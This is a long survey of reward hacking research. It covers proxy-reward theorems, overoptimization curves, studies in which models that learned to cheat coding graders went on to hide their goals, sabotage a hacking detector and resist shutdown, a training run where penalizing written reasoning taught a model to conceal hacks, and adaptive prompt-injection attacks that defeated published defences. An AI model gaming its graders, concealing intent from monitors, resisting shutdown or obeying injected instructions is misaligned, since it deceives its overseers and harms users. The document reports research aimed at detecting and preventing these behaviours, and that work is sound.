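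The argument extends to larger problems because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. In the example, every policy is a point in a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. Policies with equal true reward lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. Where a line of each kind cross inside the triangle, one of the four wedges around the crossing contains policies with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the policy at the crossing. No such wedge exists if the lines are parallel and both rewards rise in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank all policies alike.

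Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, because a wedge fits into any region of the triangle, however small. For example, choosing C 90% of the time and A 10% earns 1.8 on both rewards. Switching to C 70% of the time and B 30% raises the proxy reward to 1.85 but lowers the true reward to 1.7.

### When a useful proxy exists

A theorem that classifies nearly every proxy as hackable can't help anyone choose between proxies. It also counts policy changes that training might never make. In the example, a model that fully optimizes the proxy always chooses C, which is the best option by both measures. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

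Their second theorem partly answers this objection. If only finitely many policies are available, there is always a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. If the model has to pick A, B or C outright, a crude proxy that scores them 0, 2 and 2 is safe. It ignores the difference between B and C but never ranks a worse option above a better one.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how much a designer can leave out of a proxy. The robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms is truly worth twice as much. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable only if the details the designer leaves out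 matter no more in total than any single detail it includes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in the second theorem, which fails if all the policies lie on one line. For example, if the only choices are always A, always C and a 50–50 mixture, any proxy that isn't constant ranks them either correctly or exactly backwards. The paper also extends the first theorem to agents that plan with a learned model of the world. For these agents, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe and useful approximation.

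Training can adjust the probabilities of a language model's answers by any amount, so the finite case doesn't apply during training. It does apply when a developer chooses between, say, ten saved versions of a model. But the theorem guarantees only that some useful proxy exists for those ten, and the developer's own proxy may not be one. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

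Other researchers loosened the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy for A, B and C is safe by this standard, since maximizing it leads to C. Some useful proxies are safe in this sense, so researchers can design methods to prevent this kind of hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, trains a policy against a set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

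### Measuring overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, measured how the true reward changes during optimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to raise the reward model's score. Overoptimization means continuing to optimize that score until the true reward falls. Practitioners had often seen it, but measuring it carefully would have required very many human judgments.

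Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then compare the gold and proxy scores of any answer without asking people to rate it.

They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every answer is as probable as before and grows as the probabilities change. They defined the distance *d* as its square root. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural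 logarithms. These formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes the effect that eventually reverses it. Both depend on the optimization method and can vary with the proxy's size and training data.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* is *d* − 0.25*d*². It peaks at *d* = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5*d*, is zero. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = 4.

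| Answers sampled | Distance *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, ten answers give 83% of the largest possible gain, and a developer would have to sample an impractical number of answers to do serious harm. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the coefficients. Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

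Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

They also found things that nobody could have derived from Goodhart's law. Larger reward models held up better under optimization, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold reward at almost the same distance from its starting point. Developers commonly add a KL penalty to discourage a model from moving far from that point. Most surprisingly, the penalty in these experiments only had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not produce a higher gold reward at any given distance. The team warned that this result might depend on their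 training settings.

The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment misses any gap between people's judgments and what they want. The main results also come from one set of tasks. An experiment on one family of models can't prove a claim about every measure, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) overstates the results when it says that the experiment "proves Goodhart's law".

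### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They varied the world, the true reward and the proxy, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs with rewards that people design.

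The explanation uses a many-dimensional version of the triangle of policies. An optimizer first moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises as well. When the optimizer reaches a boundary of this shape, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward.

This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the two directions differ by at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. This means each step must raise the proxy by at least sin θ times as much as a step of the same length straight in the proxy's direction would. If θ is 30°, the designer should stop when the increase falls below half that amount. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments but lost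 between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when most runs would not have declined anyway, so the rule makes sense mainly where a decline would be very harmful.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, the true reward in best-of-*n* sampling changes direction at most once as *n* increases. They call the result "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows the true reward to rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Having at most one turning point makes the best *n* easy to find, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

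*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why optimizing an imperfect proxy need not make true performance fall. For example, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them all correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that scoring mediocre answers too low can even make training reach good answers much faster.

Recent training runs differ too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a rubric as the reward and tested it on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero throughout. Early stopping would therefore have helped the medical model but not the legal one.

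### Rare but enormous errors

KL penalties are supposed to keep a model close enough to its starting point that the reward model's errors stay small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how rare very large errors are. The probability of an error shrinks at least exponentially with its size in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

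Suppose the proxy reward is too high by a million or more for one in 10¹⁸ of the starting model's answers, and training raises that frequency to one in 100,000. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003, since nearly all the answers are as before. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same increase in frequency would require a KL divergence of about 5 million.

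Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model. Weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper bound.

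They then tested two publicly available reward models, using about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. So the catastrophic case probably doesn't apply to these models. Similarly, researchers measured the condition required by a theorem on adversarial examples and found that real data did not meet it.

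Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues had measured, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that the errors probably depend on the true reward. For example, a proxy might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large errors, in both directions, on answers of average quality. Although these errors cancel out overall, the highest scores go to the average answers whose errors raise their scores most, so a model optimized hard enough ends up giving average answers. A KL penalty may not prevent this, so Kwa and colleagues argue that the penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works.

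### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a reward model more robust, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. The gain in true reward is at most

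σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound depends on *M* because each comparison involves two answers, so *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* of them. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average, which grows very slowly.

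Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons. Doubling *M* then justifies only about 0.7 more divergence. If *p* is 1 and the developer allows enough divergence, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the two formulas fit almost equally well: √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and log *M* explained 99.0%. Statistical tests favoured √(log *M*) for the larger proxies. The results rule out a gain that grows in proportion to *M* or √*M*.

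Other fits deserve less confidence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations and warns that a close match does not establish a universal law.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply similar mathematics to much more capable systems. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed, outcome-based proxy causes a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless. Their result applies only if real environments meet these conditions, which is much harder to check than the tail of a reward model's scores.

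### Whether researchers used the theorem or the curve

The curve has had more visible use. Aouad and colleagues reused the gold-model setup, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Researchers also developed ways to slow the decline. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes work that combines several reward models to estimate how uncertain a score is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the curve to advise developers not to rely on a high reward-model score alone, but to check the final system against human judgments kept out of training.

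Aouad and colleagues describe limiting the KL divergence as a "consensus recipe", but the curve isn't the only reason for that, since developers were already using KL penalties before 2022. The experiments gave developers a way to decide how much divergence to allow, and some evidence that a penalty works no better than stopping early.

Skalse's theorem has mostly influenced other theorists, who adopted its definition, loosened it or extended it to world models. Some of this influence was on Joar Skalse's own work, since he also worked on the 2023 study of early stopping. The theorem's practical lesson, to limit optimization and validate the resulting policy, is largely the same one developers take from the curve. But the theorem applies equally to good and bad proxies, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They can use the curve for that, because they control how many answers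 to sample or how long to train.

This evidence comes from published research, but companies rarely explain how they decide when to stop training, so the curve's effect on commercial models is unclear. The 2022 coefficients came from GPT-3 models, which were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can, so a developer would at least have to measure the curve again for a current model.

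## The belief that reward hacking is a local nuisance

Overoptimization curves measure how much performance a model loses on the task it is training for, but not how learning to hack affects the rest of its behaviour. Many practitioners assumed it had no effect. They thought a model that games its tests has found a bug in the grader, the program or model that scores its answers, and that patching the grader would solve the problem. In 2025 experiments that tested this belief, some models learned to cheat on coding tests and then also hid their goals and sabotaged safety research.

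### Why a patch seemed to be enough

The belief fitted the cases people knew. The boat that circled for power-ups could only steer, so the hack had no other behaviour to corrupt. Many hacks also depend on a specific defect that engineers can find and remove. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning with teams of agents, reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during one run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's change history.

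If the belief is true, reward hacking is a quality problem, and a company can fix each grader when it finds a loophole, keep the model it has already trained, and assign its safety researchers to other work. If the belief is false, fixing a grader halfway through training may come too late, because the model has already learned something more general than how to exploit that loophole. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this possibility as a shift from a single shortcut to a habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards, which carries over to other tasks.

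Language models gave particular reason to worry because the same network writes code, gives medical advice and acts as an agent, so training it on one task can change how it does the others.

### Harmless hacks with harmful effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025) showed that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, an effect now usually called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked the model selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that expressed a wish for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In another version, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the model trained on those examples did not become hostile.

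Taylor and colleagues applied the idea to reward hacking in *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025). They collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a flawed grading rule in a small, low-stakes task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one such task, writing a thank-you note that the grader scores by counting phrases like "grateful". Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three smaller models to imitate the hacks.

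The models went on to hack in new settings. Given a choice of graders, they tended to choose the less knowledgeable one. Although the hacks in its training data were harmless, GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid shutdown.

These models copied hacks that someone had written for them. Training on a thousand examples of a cheating assistant may teach a model to play a bad character, while stumbling on a loophole during training might not. Taylor and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and asked for tests with more realistic tasks and training methods.

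Training a model to imitate mild hacks can also lead it to commit worse ones. A post titled *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on hacks that cause minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking causes serious harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% for hacks that required evading it. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the hacking probably carried over more easily.

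### Anthropic's coding environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the more realistic test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their model learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own products. The experiment had four stages.

1. They took a pretrained model and taught it that certain hacks exist. Some versions learned this from synthetic documents mixed into ordinary training text, and others from hints in their instructions.
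2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. One of the hacks made a program exit before any test had run, which the grader counted as a pass.
3. They tested the model in situations where it could lie, help a malicious person or damage someone's work.
4. They gave some versions standard safety training, with RLHF on chat answers, and tested them again.

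The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, roughly half of its answers involved reasoning about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When they had it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time by weakening a tool for detecting reward hacking. After safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

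Parts of the setup were artificial. The researchers told the model about the hacks instead of waiting for it to find them, and they chose tasks on which the hacks would work. Their results therefore show what can happen once a model hacks routinely, but not how often ordinary training leads a model to do so.

Preventing the model from hacking also prevented the misalignment, so patching graders is still worthwhile. But people who hold this belief are wrong to assume that the timing of a patch doesn't matter.

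### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

The Anthropic experiment also produced a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or even ask for it, then drop that instruction at deployment. Changing one line of the instructions to permit hacking reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

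This suggests that misalignment depends on what the model learns from a rewarded hack. The reward reinforces rule-breaking if the instructions forbid hacking or don't mention it, but obedience if they permit it. The security-class version of the insecure-code experiment also supports this interpretation.

Two teams, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues, had introduced the method in October 2025 in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. To test why it works, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to give answers that were both playful and brief, two traits that are easy to measure. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. The request had probably already made its answers brief, so the model had little left to learn about brevity. In some cases, the model ended up with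 less of the inoculated trait than it had started with.

Inoculation does not erase the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code behaved normally by default but misbehaved when told it was evil. An instruction that merely mentioned writing insecure code also caused some misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers.

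Anthropic said it had begun using inoculation prompting in training Claude. This is unusually direct evidence that an experiment changed practice, because the technique makes sense only if reward hacking can spread into other behaviour.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time, and their misalignment rose as the hacking began. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, which helps rule out the training itself as the cause. With inoculation prompts, the models still hacked but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked.

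They also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect it.

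Like the original, this replication is artificial, since the models got hints about the hacks and correct code could not pass the altered tests. An AI model also judged much of the misbehaviour, which took place in invented scenarios such as an opportunity to frame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment on other models but, as Jose and Stastny report, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ, so developers should test the method on their own models before relying on it.

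Hacking doesn't always spread far. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded hacks. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding problems, but only slightly on a second set and on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. They also trained versions to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to hack on coding tasks, and monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks.

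### Models that side with their grader

A general habit of pursuing reward is hard to detect, because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended task as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The team, from the evaluation organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

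Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Since the copies differed only in what they had read, any difference in behaviour had to come from the beliefs they got from that reading. The team ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
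|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the rates. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the same version without documents, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient. In 14 other coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preference changed little.

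The same method directly tests whether hacking is local. Højmark and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-120b before and after training that rewarded hacking. Beliefs about the grader shifted the model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. Patching one grader wouldn't remove this tendency, because the model's behaviour would adjust to what the patched grader rewards.

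The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

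### Why training spreads traits that nobody rewards

Theorists have begun to explain how a trait can spread when the grader never checks for it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use an equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a hint from the user, and the grader rewards only correct answers.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Change in probability | Share after |
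|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 30% | × 1.2 | 36% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | × 0.7 | 7% |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 30% | × 1.2 | 36% |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 30% | × 0.7 | 21% |

One training step has raised the share of answers that follow the hint from 40% to 43%, although the grader ignores hints. Following them spread because it often occurred together with being right. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the change is exactly

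Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*),

where *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and ω is the factor by which the answer's probability changes. The covariance is the average of ω*s* minus the product of the two averages. Here that is 0.43 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.03. This is the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. If hints were usually wrong, the covariance would be negative and the model would learn to ignore them.

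Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter model, with training hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. It closely matched the measured changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model. But the equation is an identity, so a close match mainly shows that they estimated its terms well. Computing ω requires the model from after the training step, so the equation can show that a trait accompanied the reward, but not why an update on coding problems makes a model more likely to lie about its goals.

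Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework and tests it on several training setups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training steps, split evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 steps of practice if there are 10 environments, but only one step if there are 1,000. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards can get all 1,000 steps either way. *Physics of RL*, a post on a mathematical toy model, likewise concludes that enough variety can let reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at the start.

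If this is right, developers could make the problem worse when they add environments so that no single loophole matters much, as they often do. The added environments could weaken individual tricks but strengthen the general habit of modelling the grader. Careful grading in each environment would still matter, but it would not remove the advantage of that habit.

### Cheating that passes between agents

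Hacking can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents whose models stayed fixed. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but they could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

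Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The promise of acceptance had a large effect by itself. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

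Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A plain warning from an honest teammate worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one warning, and only 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

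The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

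Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had the same kind of flaw. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These results fit the view that reward hacking is a local nuisance better than the training experiments do, because a teammate's cheat showed agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. If someone had repaired the test before the cheat entered the record, the agents would have had nothing to copy.

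### Google's accidental penalty

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to catch hacks. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalized whenever its reasoning mentioned a hack kept hacking under strong optimization and concealed its intent. They warned developers against using this penalty, which looks like another sensible patch.

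A training run at Google later confirmed the warning. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported that a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to the model's written reasoning during the run. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

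If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the penalty by the reasoning alone would have thought it a success. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, which limits how much the exact figures mean.

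Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident may not have caused that policy, because the advice was already circulating. Khursheed and colleagues, for example, cite Baker and colleagues as a reason for leaving their model's reasoning unsupervised. But the accident gave Google its own measurement to justify a rule that otherwise looks like ignoring evidence of cheating.

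### Did everyone already know?

Some people had expected hacking to spread. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra argued that ordinary training methods could produce a model that optimizes for its reward rather than for the task. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues found that models trained on easily gamed tasks occasionally tampered with their own reward later. A researcher who heard about the Anthropic result could truthfully say that others had predicted it. If the result had been negative, they could have said that a trick learned in coding obviously wouldn't spread to other behavior. Either result would have seemed obvious afterwards, as with Lazarsfeld's inverted findings about soldiers.

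Before publishing *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. When announcing the paper, Owain Evans, who led the project, said the researchers surveyed had found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its praise of Hitler.

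A forecast recorded in advance is the best protection against hindsight because nobody can revise it to fit the outcome. Mixing the real results with invented ones also helps, because researchers who see only one proposed result may guess that it is true and call it likely. A survey also includes people who would otherwise stay silent, whereas the people who speak up after publication are often those who predicted the result.

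The survey is a limited test of this belief because it concerned insecure code, not reward hacking, and its respondents were safety researchers, who may think differently from the engineers who build graders. It also can't show how surprising the later studies were. By November 2025, researchers had known about emergent misalignment for nine months and had good reason to expect more of it, though MacDiarmid and colleagues still used the word "surprisingly" for their main finding. The survey would have been more useful if respondents had given probabilities instead of ratings of surprise, since the value of a test depends on how likely people think each result is.

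## The belief that prompt injection is unavoidable, tested by attack

People had been predicting publicly since 2022 that prompt injection would be very hard to stop, so there was no need to survey researchers about it, as Betley and colleagues had to do for emergent misalignment. In 2025 one team tested the prediction by attacking eight published defences, and a second team later attacked twelve. They got past every one. By then some engineers had given up on making the model resist injection and were designing systems that limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

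### From a blog post to official warnings

Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions. Willison first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterized queries that prevent SQL injection, then came to doubt that one was possible for language models. Later that week he published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* and *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, in which he argued that if a filter is a language model, its builder can't know that it will catch every attack. He had a few striking examples and a good argument, but no systematic test of any defence.

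In those examples the attacker was the user, who could mostly embarrass the company running the model. In February 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described a more serious threat in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker could plant instructions in a web page and wait for someone else's assistant to read them, which they demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They wrote that effective mitigations were lacking at the time, which leaves open whether later defences could work.

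On 8 December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The centre argues that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, because language models mix data and instructions. It calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, after the security term "confused deputy", which means a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The centre advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

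Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its browser. The post says that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

The British centre argues from how current models work and OpenAI argues from an analogy, so neither proves its claim. OpenAI's claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it would still be true if attacks almost never succeeded. In the same post, OpenAI says it expects to keep reducing the real-world risk. Neither statement includes how often attacks succeed, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

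OpenAI's post describes how it used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model can test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders never see, before producing a final version. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the updated agent to all users. The post doesn't give the attacks' success rates before or after this training, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

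### Eight defences, then twelve

Qiusi Zhan and colleagues ran the earlier of the two large tests in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They designed an attack for each of eight defences, which included detectors, protective instructions and extra training. Every defence failed, with its attack succeeding more than 50% of the time. The agents ran on small open models whose internals the attackers could inspect, so a company with a larger, private model could argue that the result did not apply to its model.

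That argument became harder to make in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had attacked twelve defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 study of thirteen image defences.

In all their attacks, the attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to the goal, keeps what worked and revises it. They ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model suggests the revisions, and with people, in an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the successes by hand because automatic graders can also be fooled.

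| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | every case tested |
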